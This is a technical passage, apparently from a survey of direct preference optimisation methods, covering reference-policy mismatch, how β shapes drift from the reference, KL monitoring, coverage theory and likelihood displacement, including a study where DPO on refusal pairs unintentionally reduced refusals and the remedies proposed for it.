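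On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO scored 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2 after adjustment for length, compared with 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, CPO scored 32.6% and DPO scored 28.9%, and their 90% intervals do not quite overlap.

In a harder test, Yang and colleagues deliberately damaged the reference by fine-tuning the model on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained on the remaining pairs with their correct labels. DPO's length-adjusted scores were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, while CPO's were 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. A newer judge model graded these runs, so the scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. Many pairs in the DPO runs stayed just below δ = 0, whereas most pairs in the CPO runs crossed it. This is good evidence that a bad reference can hold DPO back. A smaller β would also let DPO move further from the reference, so the size of CPO's advantage may depend on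 the β chosen for DPO.

### Pairs on which the reference prefers the loser

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, approach the same problem through DPO's gradient, where the weight on a pair, σ(−βh), can shrink while the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. They call this premature satisfaction. Suppose β = 1, the reference's gap is −3 and the policy's gap has moved from −3 to −1. The policy still makes the rejected response e times as likely as the preferred one, but h has risen from 0 to 2, so the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12.

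Whether the push fades too early depends on how certain the label is. If 88% of people prefer the winner, both RLHF and DPO should stop at h = 2 when β = 1. In that case, premature satisfaction means that the policy has reached the optimum the two methods share, and that optimum ranks the pair wrongly. If everyone prefers the winner, the push should continue, and its weakness only slows training.

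The example also uses a much larger β than the 0.01 or 0.1 that Yuan and colleagues considered in their DPO experiments. With the same gaps, the weight would be 0.45 at β = 0.1 and 0.495 at β = 0.01. Fading therefore matters mainly for pairs with gaps of tens of nats. The spread that Yang and colleagues measured suggests that such pairs are common.

With a better reference policy, there are fewer pairs where the reference ranks the losing response above the winning one, but some remain. Yuan and colleagues measured δ_ref on UltraFeedback for three versions of Llama-3-8B: the base model, the SFT model and a model already trained on preferences with SimPO. Even the SimPO model ranked the losing response higher on about 45% of the pairs.

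Their method, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), replaces δ_ref in the DPO loss with max(0, δ_ref). This leaves the loss unchanged when the reference favours the preferred response, and makes it the same as with a neutral reference when the reference favours the rejected one. In the example with gaps of −3 and −1, the weight becomes 0.73 instead of 0.12, and it falls to 0.5 only when the policy gives the two responses equal probability.

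In a comparison on Llama-3-8B with identical data and settings, HyPO ranked 60.4% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 55.9% for DPO. HyPO's responses also beat DPO's in 55.9% of comparisons scored by a judge model, and the two methods took about the same time to train.

HyPO's average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO comes only partly from clipping the reference gap. The full version also uses a SimPO-trained model as its reference and adds a fixed margin of 10. On Llama 3, it beat DPO by an average of 8.9 points across four AlpacaEval scores. Without those two additions, the lead fell to 4.7 points, so clipping alone accounts for slightly more than half of the gain.

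Yang and colleagues tested the same clipping as a baseline for CPO. Its length-adjusted score was 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO. This does not contradict Yuan and colleagues, because the comparison is with CPO, not DPO. The result is also relevant to E-CPOC, a method that Yang and colleagues derive but do not test, which imposes a minimum gap on every recorded pair. Rearranging the E-CPOC loss gives the smoothed version of HyPO, with the minimum gap as the clipping threshold, so the baseline that CPO outperformed is close to E-CPOC with a minimum gap of zero.

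When people disagree, clipping does not always produce the majority's ranking, because it applies only to comparisons in which the label contradicts the reference. If the label records a minority's choice and the reference agrees with it, HyPO keeps the reference's full gap. Suppose 60% of people prefer y to y', the reference's gap is −30 and β is 0.1. The gap is −26 at DPO's optimum and −4.8 at HyPO's, so HyPO removes most of the reference's preference for y', but y' remains more likely. Only a majority of more than two thirds is certain to prevail, however strongly the reference favours the other response.

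HyPO also loses the link to the KL-regularised objective, because the clipped gaps may not match any single reference distribution. For example, clipping might set the gaps between A and B and between A and C to zero, which implies no gap between B and C, but leave that gap at 0.5.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge another drawback of HyPO: sometimes the reference ranks a pair correctly and the label is wrong. DPO's gradient on such a pair weakens as the policy moves away from the reference, whereas HyPO's stays large until the policy has adopted the mistaken ranking.

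## Does the coefficient β control how far the policy moves?

At the optimum, the margin between two responses is their reward difference divided by β, so a smaller β should take the policy further from its reference. In RLHF, β also acts directly during training, because it multiplies a KL divergence estimated on the policy's own responses. Direct preference losses have no such term, so β limits the KL divergence only indirectly, through a loss on recorded pairs, and it also changes how fast the policy learns.

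### The same penalty on different samples

Near the reference, a smooth direct loss penalises h² on pairs from μ. The KL term also penalises h², but on samples from the current policy.

To see this, write a(y) for log [π(y)/π_ref(y)], whose average over the policy's own responses is KL(π, π_ref). A change in the weights alters both the sampling probabilities and a(y), so the gradient has two parts:

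∇KL = average of a(y) · ∇log π(y) + average of ∇log π(y).

The second average is zero because it is the gradient of the sum of all probabilities, which is always 1. Since π_ref is constant, ∇a(y) = ∇log π(y), so the first average is the average of ∇[½a(y)²]. Reducing the KL divergence therefore means sampling responses from the current policy, holding them fixed, and shrinking their squared log-ratios a(y)².

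For a pair, h = a(y) − a(y'). If both responses come independently from π, then

average of ∇[½h²] = average of [a(y) − a(y')] · [∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y')] = 2∇KL.

The cross terms vanish because each contains the average of ∇log π, which is zero. The other two terms contribute ∇KL each, so the matching penalty is ¼h². Tang and colleagues give it as ½h² because a stray factor of ½ in their derivation cancels the 2 from adding these terms. This error does not change the direction of the gradient.

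How far the policy moves depends more on the source of the samples than on β. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), a reinforcement learning paper, shows that the squared log-ratio gives an unbiased KL gradient on samples from the current policy but a biased one on samples from an earlier version. Preference pairs often come from other models altogether.

Suppose the recorded pairs compare only A and B from the three-response example. The policies (0.19, 0.21, 0.60) and (0.475, 0.525, 0) both have a margin of about 1 between A and B, so they get the same penalty, but their KL divergences from the reference are 0.05 and 1.03.

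Tang and colleagues' counterexample shows how training can get stuck far from the reference. Responses are points on a line, and the reference is a mixture of three Gaussian bumps centred at −0.8, 0 and 0.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The policy is the reference shifted by an adjustable amount c, and μ consists of three narrower bumps at random positions. At c = 0, the penalty and the KL divergence are both zero, but the penalty has other minima, some at values of c far from zero.

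Such minima can arise when the policy's bumps line up with the wrong bumps of the reference. At c = 0.8, the policy's bumps are at 0, 0.8 and 1.6. Near 0 and 0.8, the policy and the reference have the same shape and differ in height by a factor of 4/3. If the data lie there, ½h² is at most about 0.17. But the policy puts 30% of its probability near 1.6, where the reference has almost none, so the KL divergence is about 9.6.

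A language model starts training at the reference, which corresponds to c = 0, so it is less likely to end up in a distant minimum. Tang and colleagues tracked the penalty and the KL divergence while training summarisation models with the squared loss. The two rose together when β was large, but the relationship weakened when β was small and the policy moved quickly. The paper describes the KL divergence as varying far more drastically than the penalty, even where they rose together. The KL divergence did change more in absolute terms, from about 0.3 to 32, while the penalty went from 0.03 to 3.2. But both grew about a hundredfold, so in this region the penalty is a reasonable proxy for KL on a different scale.

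### Quality rises and then falls with distance

Tang and colleagues then tested how distance affects quality. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on human comparisons of summaries, and used it to relabel the training pairs and evaluate the results. They trained much smaller policies for 20,000 steps with each of the six GPO losses, over a wide range of β and at two learning rates. Every 2,000 steps, they used the preference model to compare the policies' summaries with those of a fixed, strong policy that had been trained online against the same preference model.

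For every loss, the win rate rose with the KL divergence at first and then fell. The six curves look alike and peak at about the same divergence, but the best β was about 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses and about 10 for most of the others. With the logistic loss, β = 0.01 soon produced a large divergence and poor summaries, while β = 100 kept the policy too close to the reference to do well. Between these extremes, runs with neighbouring values of β passed through similar combinations of divergence and win rate at different times, so stopping earlier can partly substitute for a larger β.

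The best values of β were different even in a closely related second experiment. Tang and colleagues trained on the original human labels and had the language model PaLM 2 compare 2,000 summaries with the SFT model's. All six losses did best with β between 0.1 and 1.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same hump in larger models. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC to train Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, at seven values of β, with GPT-4 as the judge. A smaller β led to a larger KL divergence at the end of training. With weak regularisation, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models performed best a quarter of the way through one pass over the data, then got worse as the divergence kept growing.

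At the same β, the smallest model moved much further from the reference than the larger ones and over-optimised almost immediately. IPO stayed closer to the reference than DPO and SLiC, as Azar and colleagues had predicted. Part of this difference comes from the scale of β, because the squared loss used for IPO here initially regularises like DPO with twice the β.

Rafailov and colleagues described the hump with a formula borrowed from work on RLHF. It gives quality as d · (a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula. The data therefore support a rise and fall in quality, but not this particular formula.

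### Sweeps over β on chat models

The early open chat models Zephyr and Tulu 2 both used DPO with β = 0.1. In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested whether that was a good choice, starting from the SFT versions of the same two models. The table gives the resulting models' length-adjusted scores on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's responses to 804 prompts with its own.

| β | Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Tulu 2, 7 billion parameters |
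|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate |

Both models did best at a β well below 0.1, and both got worse when β was lowered a little further. Some of the differences are small relative to sampling error, which is roughly one point for a score near 15 on a test of this size, but Tulu 2's collapse at β = 0.005 is much clearer. A 1.5-billion-parameter model also peaked at β = 0.02, scoring 5.89 against 4.82 before training, and degenerated at 0.001.

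Liu and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures in individual tokens. For each token in the vocabulary, they averaged the change in its log-probability between the reference and the trained Mistral model. Most tokens changed little, but a small group changed greatly, and this group grew as β shrank. An average change of −10, for example, makes a token about 22,000 times less likely. Among common tokens, the end-of-sequence token, which stops the response, had the largest average drop. Models trained with a smaller β generally wrote longer responses.

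The KL penalty does little to prevent such changes, because the divergence stays small when a policy stops producing text that the reference would write. Suppose the reference ends a response at some point with probability one half. If training almost removes that ending and the other tokens keep their relative probabilities, the penalty for the change at β = 0.01 is only 0.007. A policy can therefore almost stop ending its responses while its total divergence remains moderate.

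Smaller values of β also slightly increased hallucination in *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), which trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 3,000 pairs and tested it on 22,267 questions. Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raised the share of confident hallucinations from 7.32% to 7.64%.

### β also scales the updates

In the usual interpretation of β, a smaller value permits more drift from the reference. *SP^2DPO* (2026) gives the opposite interpretation, in which a larger β enforces stronger updates and a smaller β keeps the policy closer to the reference. This can be true of a training run, even though the usual interpretation is correct at the optimum.

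*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) explains how both can occur. The DPO gradient weights each pair by β · σ(−βh). The β inside the sigmoid affects how soon this weight fades, while the β in front scales every update, including the first, when the weight is β/2. Under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), dividing β by ten makes the first update ten times smaller, just as dividing the learning rate by ten would.

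Real training runs end before they reach the optimum. Kruzhilov models this by assuming that a pair stops moving once its push falls below a tolerance t, which stands for gradient noise, a decaying learning rate and a limited number of steps. Setting β · σ(−βh) = t gives 1 + e^(βh) = β/t, and so

h_stop = (1/β) · log(β/t − 1).

If β is at most 2t, the initial push β/2 is no larger than the tolerance t, so the policy never leaves the reference. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Above it, a larger β lets training continue for longer, but the factor 1/β shrinks the margin. With v = β/t − 1, the margin when training stops is h_stop = log v / [t(1 + v)]. Its derivative is zero when log v = 1 + 1/v, which gives v ≈ 3.59, so the margin peaks at β ≈ 4.6t, where it is about 0.28/t.

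With t = 0.0006, the dead zone ends at β = 0.0012. The stopping margin is 424 at β = 0.002, peaks at 464 near β = 0.0028, and falls to 275 at β = 0.01 and 51 at β = 0.1.

Under this formula, a pair with unanimous labels stops at the margin that exact DPO would choose if a fraction t/β of the labels were reversed. When β is very small, this margin is close to the one exact DPO would choose for evenly split labels.

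Kruzhilov tested the prediction by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 36,000 pairs from HelpSteer3, using SGD and the same learning rate throughout. The measurements below come from the epoch in which each run best separated held-out pairs.

| β | KL divergence per token | Mean margin h on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 |
| 0.002 | 0.83 | 122 |
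| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 |
| 0.003 | 0.99 | 152 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 |

The policy moved furthest at an intermediate β, as predicted. This is strong evidence against distance always rising or always falling as β increases, but it is a weaker test of the formula. Kruzhilov estimated t from the same sweep, and the observed average margins are only about a third as large as the formula predicts. The policy also moved inside the dead zone, where the run at β = 0.001 reached a divergence of 0.35 per token.

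The β at which the policy moves furthest also depends on the learning rate. In Kruzhilov's model, t is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so doubling the rate would halve that β.

### AdamW and the centred loss

Developers usually train language models with AdamW rather than plain SGD. AdamW divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so multiplying every gradient by β has almost no effect on the updates, and only the β inside the sigmoid still matters.

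This cancellation fails when the gradients are about as small as the constant, usually 10^(−8), that AdamW adds to avoid dividing by zero. Kruzhilov estimates that, at the start of training, this constant halves the updates at a β of about 10^(−5) in one setup and 7 × 10^(−7) in another, both far below the usual range of 0.01 to 0.2. In AdamW runs on UltraFeedback, policies with β of 10^(−6) or less stayed close to the reference, while one with β = 0.001 clearly moved. The estimate does not fully explain why the low-β policies stayed close, because at β = 10^(−6) the updates should start at about 60% of their normal size and recover as the gradients grow.

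For other cases, Kruzhilov proposes dividing the DPO loss by β and subtracting a constant:

L_centred = (1/β) · log [(1 + e^(−βh))/2].

Dividing the DPO loss by β keeps the same optimum, but the push on the margin h becomes σ(−βh), which starts at 0.5 whatever β is. The stopping margin, where the push falls to a threshold t, becomes (1/β) · log[(1 − t)/t], so a smaller β always gives a larger margin, with no dead zone or peak. As β approaches zero, the loss becomes −h/2, which pushes every margin up at constant strength without limit.

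Under SGD, the centred loss is the same as DPO with the learning rate divided by β, so it should not produce better models. In a comparison with matched learning rates and eight random seeds, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores were 54.7% for DPO and 55.5% for the centred loss, which is within the variation between runs. The benefit is that developers can change β without changing the speed of training.

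Kruzhilov's results do not contradict those of Liu and colleagues. Even in the SGD sweep, the policy moved further as β fell from 0.3 to 0.003, a range that includes all of Liu and colleagues' values (0.1 to 0.005). An optimiser such as AdamW would extend this range much further down. Liu and colleagues' models also showed signs of moving too far. Tulu 2 degenerated at β = 0.005, and extreme token changes became more common in the Mistral model as β fell, whereas a policy in the dead zone would score about the same as its reference.

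The best β ranges from about 10 in Tang and colleagues' summarisation test to 0.003 or less in Gorbatovski and colleagues' chat experiments. This range is unsurprising because the studies differ in model, response length, number of training steps and learning rate, all of which affect how far a policy moves at a given β. A β taken from another study is therefore only a starting point for a new sweep.

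### What to monitor instead of the loss

The DPO loss is a poor measure of how far a policy has moved, because it depends only on the product of β and the margin h. A margin of 100 at β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 at β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313. Kruzhilov trained two sets of models on UltraFeedback with SGD, halving the learning rate when doubling β, and averaged the results over four seeds.

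| After six epochs | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 0.521 | 0.522 |
| KL divergence per token | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 48.6% | 62.4% |

From the first epoch onwards, the two runs' validation losses stayed within about 0.005 of each other, yet one policy had almost three times the divergence of the other and scored 14 points lower. On HelpSteer3, a similar pair of runs with matching losses differed about tenfold in divergence. The losses matched less closely on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless responses, a noisier dataset, so such a close match is not guaranteed.

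To check directly how far the policy has moved, one can sample responses from it on held-out prompts and average log [π(y)/π_ref(y)]. Half the squared log-ratio has the right gradient but is not a substitute, because its average is generally not the KL divergence (*EMA Policy Gradient*, 2026). In the three-response example at β = 1, it averages 0.35, while the divergence is 0.30. The average log-ratio is noisy when the policy has barely moved, and one of Kruzhilov's estimates came out slightly negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence. It can also miss extreme changes in the probabilities of individual tokens, especially the end-of-sequence token, so these need a separate measure.

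Developers can track the margin h on the recorded pairs without multiplying it by β. Kruzhilov also computes the logistic loss of the policy's own gap, −log σ(δ), which is comparable across runs because it leaves out each run's β. Neither measure shows whether the policy has improved. In the HelpSteer3 sweep, Kruzhilov's loss was lowest where the KL divergence was highest. Rafailov and colleagues found that, within a given model size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward tracked the win rate. To choose β, developers therefore need to judge sampled responses at several checkpoints and consider the divergence at each one.

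## What happens to responses the data do not cover?

A direct preference loss does not determine the probability of a response that never appears in the recorded pairs. For a language model, this applies to nearly all possible text. In an example from Azar and colleagues, the reference policy is uniform over three responses, y1, y2 and y3, but the data distribution μ produces only y1 and y2, each half the time.

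Suppose everyone prefers y1 to y2. Their win rates against μ are then 3/4 and 1/4, so at β = 1 any policy that makes y1 e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as likely as y2 minimizes the population IPO loss. All three policies below do this.

| π(y1) | π(y2) | π(y3) | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

IPO's original objective constrains the probabilities of uncovered responses much more tightly. At its optimum, each response's probability is proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(w(y)/β), where w is the win rate. The data include no comparisons with y3, but its win rate must lie between 0 and 1, so at β = 1 its probability must lie between 0.23 and 0.44. The loss on pairs does not impose this restriction.

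A KL penalty averaged over the policy's own responses does not have this gap, because it weights log [π(y3)/π_ref(y3)] by how often the policy generates y3. Among all policies with the lowest loss, the second in the table has the smallest divergence from the reference policy, so adding even a tiny penalty would select it. The penalty keeps the probability of y3 close to its reference value whether or not y3 is a good response.

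Starting training from the reference also helps keep the probabilities of uncovered responses near their reference values. If each response has its own adjustable score, comparisons of y1 with y2 don't change y3's score, and plain gradient descent lowers y3's probability only from 0.333 to 0.326. But in a neural network, where all responses share the same weights, y3's probability can change a lot.

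### How much coverage each method needs

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) formalize this difference in theorems about coverage. They assume that the compared responses come from the reference policy (μ = π_ref) and that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with bounded rewards.

Global coverage means that a constant C exists such that, for every policy π, every prompt and every response,

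π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C.

Local coverage requires such a bound only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference is at most ε. The constant for these policies, C_ε, is never larger than C and can be much smaller.

Their first result is that accurate implicit rewards on the reference's responses do not guarantee a good DPO policy. If global coverage fails, a policy's implicit reward can have a mean squared error of at most e on those responses while J(π) = −∞, where J is the KL-regularised objective (Proposition 4.1). The proof uses a reference that produces only y1 and y2. It starts from the optimal policy and lowers both probabilities until each implicit reward is √e too low. The freed probability goes to y3, which the reference never produces, so the KL divergence is infinite. At β = 0.1, an error of only 0.01 in each reward frees 9.5% of the probability. Proposition 4.2 gives the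 same result for IPO, even for a policy that minimises the IPO loss exactly.

The divergence is infinite only if the reference gives a response a probability of exactly zero, which language models rarely do. If the reference gave y3 a probability of 10^(−60), moving 9.5% of the policy's probability to it would add about 13 nats to the divergence and subtract 1.3 from J. This loss is finite, though the response itself may also be bad.

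The positive result is that global coverage is enough (Theorem 4.1):

J(π_opt) − J(π_DPO) = O(C · √e).

For a language model, this guarantee is almost useless in practice. If some policy always gives a particular response y, then C is at least 1/π_ref(y), which can easily be 10^60 for a 200-token response.

RLHF needs only local coverage, provided that the reward model's outputs stay between −R and R. The reason is a bound on the KL divergence of the optimal policy for the fitted reward r:

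KL(π_RLHF, π_ref) = (average of r under π_RLHF)/β − log Z ≤ 2R/β.

The inequality holds because log Z is at least the reference's average reward divided by β, and two average rewards can differ by at most 2R. So the policy stays within a known distance of the reference, and its shortfall is O(C_ε · √e), where ε = 2R/β and e is now the reward model's error (Theorem 4.2).

This separation between RLHF and DPO depends on the reward being bounded. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail in the same way if the reward model could give y3 an unlimited score. They consider this unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards, whereas nothing naturally bounds DPO's implicit reward on unseen text. The resulting limit on the RLHF policy's divergence from the reference is also loose. With rewards between −2 and 2 and β = 0.05, it allows 80 nats, more than the DPO policies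 in their experiments reached. C_ε can also be very large, because a policy that stays within 2 nats of the reference and gives a response 10% of the time may have multiplied that response's probability by roughly e^20.

### Adding a KL penalty on fresh samples

Song and colleagues' remedy keeps the DPO loss on the recorded pairs and adds λ · KL(π, π_ref), estimated from responses that the current policy generates during training. These responses need no labels or reward model. They call the method hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which is unrelated to Yuan and colleagues' method of the same name.

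They trained Pythia models on Reddit summaries with three random seeds, and GPT-4 judged 600 summaries from each.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 45 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | Hybrid | 46.4% | 27 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | Hybrid | 50.5% | 49 |

The smaller model's gain is less than two standard deviations, while the larger model's is clearer. When training was extended to five epochs, the divergence also grew less with the hybrid. But both methods used β = 0.05, so the comparison does not show whether DPO would have done as well with a larger β or with earlier stopping.

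In a chat experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after the hybrid. This version of the hybrid also penalised length, which may account for part of the difference. Generating responses increased the time per epoch from 3 hours to 18. The hybrid's summaries still fell short of published results for PPO.

### Why the preferred response can become less likely

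Training can move probability from both recorded responses to unseen ones, because the loss still falls as long as the rejected response's log-probability drops faster than the preferred one's. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's log-probability.

Some of this is simple arithmetic. If both responses in each pair are independent samples from the reference, the average change in their log-probabilities, taken over winners and losers together, is −KL(π_ref, π). The average difference between the winner's change and the loser's is the mean margin h. Therefore

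average change in log π(y_w) = ½ · (mean h) − KL(π_ref, π).

With a mean margin of 40 and a divergence of 30, the preferred responses lose 10 on average and the rejected ones lose 50. The preferred responses gain only if this reversed divergence is less than half the mean margin.

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reviews a stronger argument, that DPO inevitably makes preferred responses less likely. This is true if the preferred responses alone are distributed like the reference's output, because their average change in log-probability is then −KL(π_ref, π), which is never positive. Song and colleagues object that developers more naturally sample both responses from the reference. Under that assumption, preferred responses can become less likely, but not inevitably.

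#### A one-token example

Averages do not show where the lost probability goes, so Razin and colleagues look at the last step of the model's computation. The model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, the unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product of the two. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to add up to 1.

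When DPO trains the model to prefer No to Never, it moves the hidden embedding in the direction

(unembedding of No) − (unembedding of Never).

Moving the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the dispreferred token's raises the logit of every token whose unembedding points that way, whether or not it appears in the data. Suppose No is preferred to Never, and the unembeddings are single numbers that measure how negative a word is: 2 for Never, 1 for No and −1 for Yes. The direction is 1 − 2 = −1, towards less negative words. Moving the hidden embedding by t in that direction changes the logit of Never by −2t, that of No by −t and that of Yes by +t. The margin h between No and Never is t, so the DPO loss falls as t increases.

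| Margin h | DPO loss at β = 1 | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.13 | 0.001 | 0.86 |

The last policy has learned that No is better than Never, but it usually answers Yes. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is 1.6 nats, and nearly all of that comes from Yes, a response the loss never evaluates.

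Real models behave similarly. Razin and colleagues trained three models with DPO on one prompt at a time, using ten prompts with one-token answers. They trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", but the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely.

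Displacement can also be harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants of the same word, such as lowercase "yes", became more likely. The effect also appeared with IPO and in models without prior supervised fine-tuning. Earlier work had attributed displacement to long responses, multiple training examples or the fine-tuning stage, but these experiments show that none of them is necessary.

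#### Longer responses

For longer responses, similarity between the hidden embeddings matters as well. Razin and colleagues add up the hidden embeddings at every position of the preferred response to get a vector S_w, do the same for the rejected response to get S_l, and define the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) as

CHES = ⟨S_w, S_l⟩ − ‖S_w‖².

Their theory predicts more displacement when this score is high. To test this, they trained three models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. As predicted, the higher the score, the more probability the preferred responses lost, and with low-scoring pairs they became more likely. Neither the number of edits separating the two texts nor the similarity of their final hidden embeddings predicted the effect. Almost all inner products between hidden embeddings are positive, so a long rejected response raises the raw score.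 To filter data, the paper uses a version normalised for length.

### Pushing down an unlikely response

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a second mechanism, which comes from the softmax function. A gradient step of size η that reduces a token's log-probability lowers its logit by η(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. The step also raises the logit of every other token in proportion to that other token's probability, by η times its value, so the most likely of these other tokens gains the most. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

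For example, let tokens A, B, C and D have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and let the learning rate η be 1. One gradient step on the logits to lower D's log-probability changes the probabilities to 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. D loses only 0.008, but A gains 0.10, mostly from B and C. If D is already unlikely, pushing it down mainly makes the distribution more peaked.

In DPO, the push towards the preferred response partly offsets squeezing. Where the two responses share the same preceding text, as at the first token, the extra terms cancel exactly, so only the logits of the two recorded tokens receive a direct push. After the responses diverge, the two pushes act in different contexts and may not cancel. Squeezing is therefore mainly a problem later in a response, while the unembedding mechanism operates from the first token.

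Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 pairs and tracked the log-probabilities of many other texts, including paraphrases of both responses. During DPO, every type of response they tracked became less likely. To find which tokens gained probability, they summed the log-probabilities of the model's most likely next token at each position of the preferred response. This sum rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. They suggest that this growing concentration of probability on the most likely tokens explains why over-trained models repeat phrases.

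Later work refines this account. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds that, in models that process both images and text, squeezing occurs when the rejected response is an "easy negative", for which the loss is small but the gradient from the rejected response remains disproportionately large. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply, because steps against the rejected response make errors grow fastest there. It proposes computing each gradient at a slightly perturbed point, which dampens movement in those directions. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, and derives a score that can identify harmful tokens before an update.

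### When a model learns to refuse less

The squeezing effect suggests using responses that the model itself is likely to produce, since lowering their probability disturbs the probabilities of other responses less. Similar responses remain a problem, however. In their most practical experiment, Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct generate two responses to each unsafe request, preferred refusals to non-refusals, and trained the model with DPO. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

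For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training the model to prefer one refusal over another resembles training it to prefer "No" over "Never", and probability shifted to answers that complied with the prompt. Training only on these pairs lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of two non-refusals.

Several remedies change the loss or the data:

- **Adding a likelihood term.** The loss gains −λ log π(y_w), much as in SLiC-HF. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a similar term in RRHF, an early method for ranked lists. In the example with No and Never, λ = 1 stops training at a margin of 0.43, with No at 0.76 and Yes at 0.21. In the refusal experiment, the term prevented the fall in refusals.
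- **Filtering the pairs.** Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. This raised refusal rates more than the likelihood term did. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that refusals fell again.
- **Using more distinct responses.** Training on pairs from a varied set of models, labelled by people, made the preferred responses more likely and avoided the problem.
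- **Fine-tuning on both responses first.** Ren and Sutherland ran supervised fine-tuning on the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely when DPO began. Before DPO, this model won only 47% of comparisons with the usual pipeline. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude.
- **Weakening the downward push.** *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* uses prior knowledge to soften the pressure on the rejected response.

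A theoretical weakness of the likelihood term is that it barely penalises the policy for moving probability to responses that the reference almost never gives. Averaged over the reference's responses, the term equals KL(π_ref, π) plus a constant, so moving 10% of the probability to one such response increases it by only −ln 0.9, or about 0.11.

#### When falling probabilities are desirable

A policy can be right to move probability away from both recorded responses if a better one exists. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses, y1, y2 and y3, whose rewards are linear in two features. Their features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the data compare only y1 and y2. The paper prints the reward weights as 10 and 1, which makes the unseen y3 the worst response, so DPO would make it less likely, contrary to the text. The example works if the weights are swapped, which gives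 rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. Comparisons of y1 with y2 then show how much the second feature adds to the reward. From a uniform reference at β = 1, the optimal policy gives y3 a probability of 0.99 and makes both recorded responses less likely.

Simulations with 100 responses and 16 features agreed. Only 50 of the responses appeared in the data, yet both DPO and reinforcement learning made the best unseen response more likely and the preferred responses less likely. When responses shared no features, DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses without any evidence that they were good. Plain gradient descent from a uniform policy, with a separate logit for each response, could not produce that rise, so the rise probably came from some other detail of the set-up. A drop in the preferred response's probability does not by itself show whether training has failed, because that depends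 on which responses became more likely, and the pairs do not contain them.

### Replacing the KL divergence

Instead of trusting the network to extrapolate, developers can make large increases in probability harder to justify. The KL penalty is one member of a family, the f-divergences. With u(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y),

D_f(π, π_ref) = the sum over y of π_ref(y) · f(u(y)),

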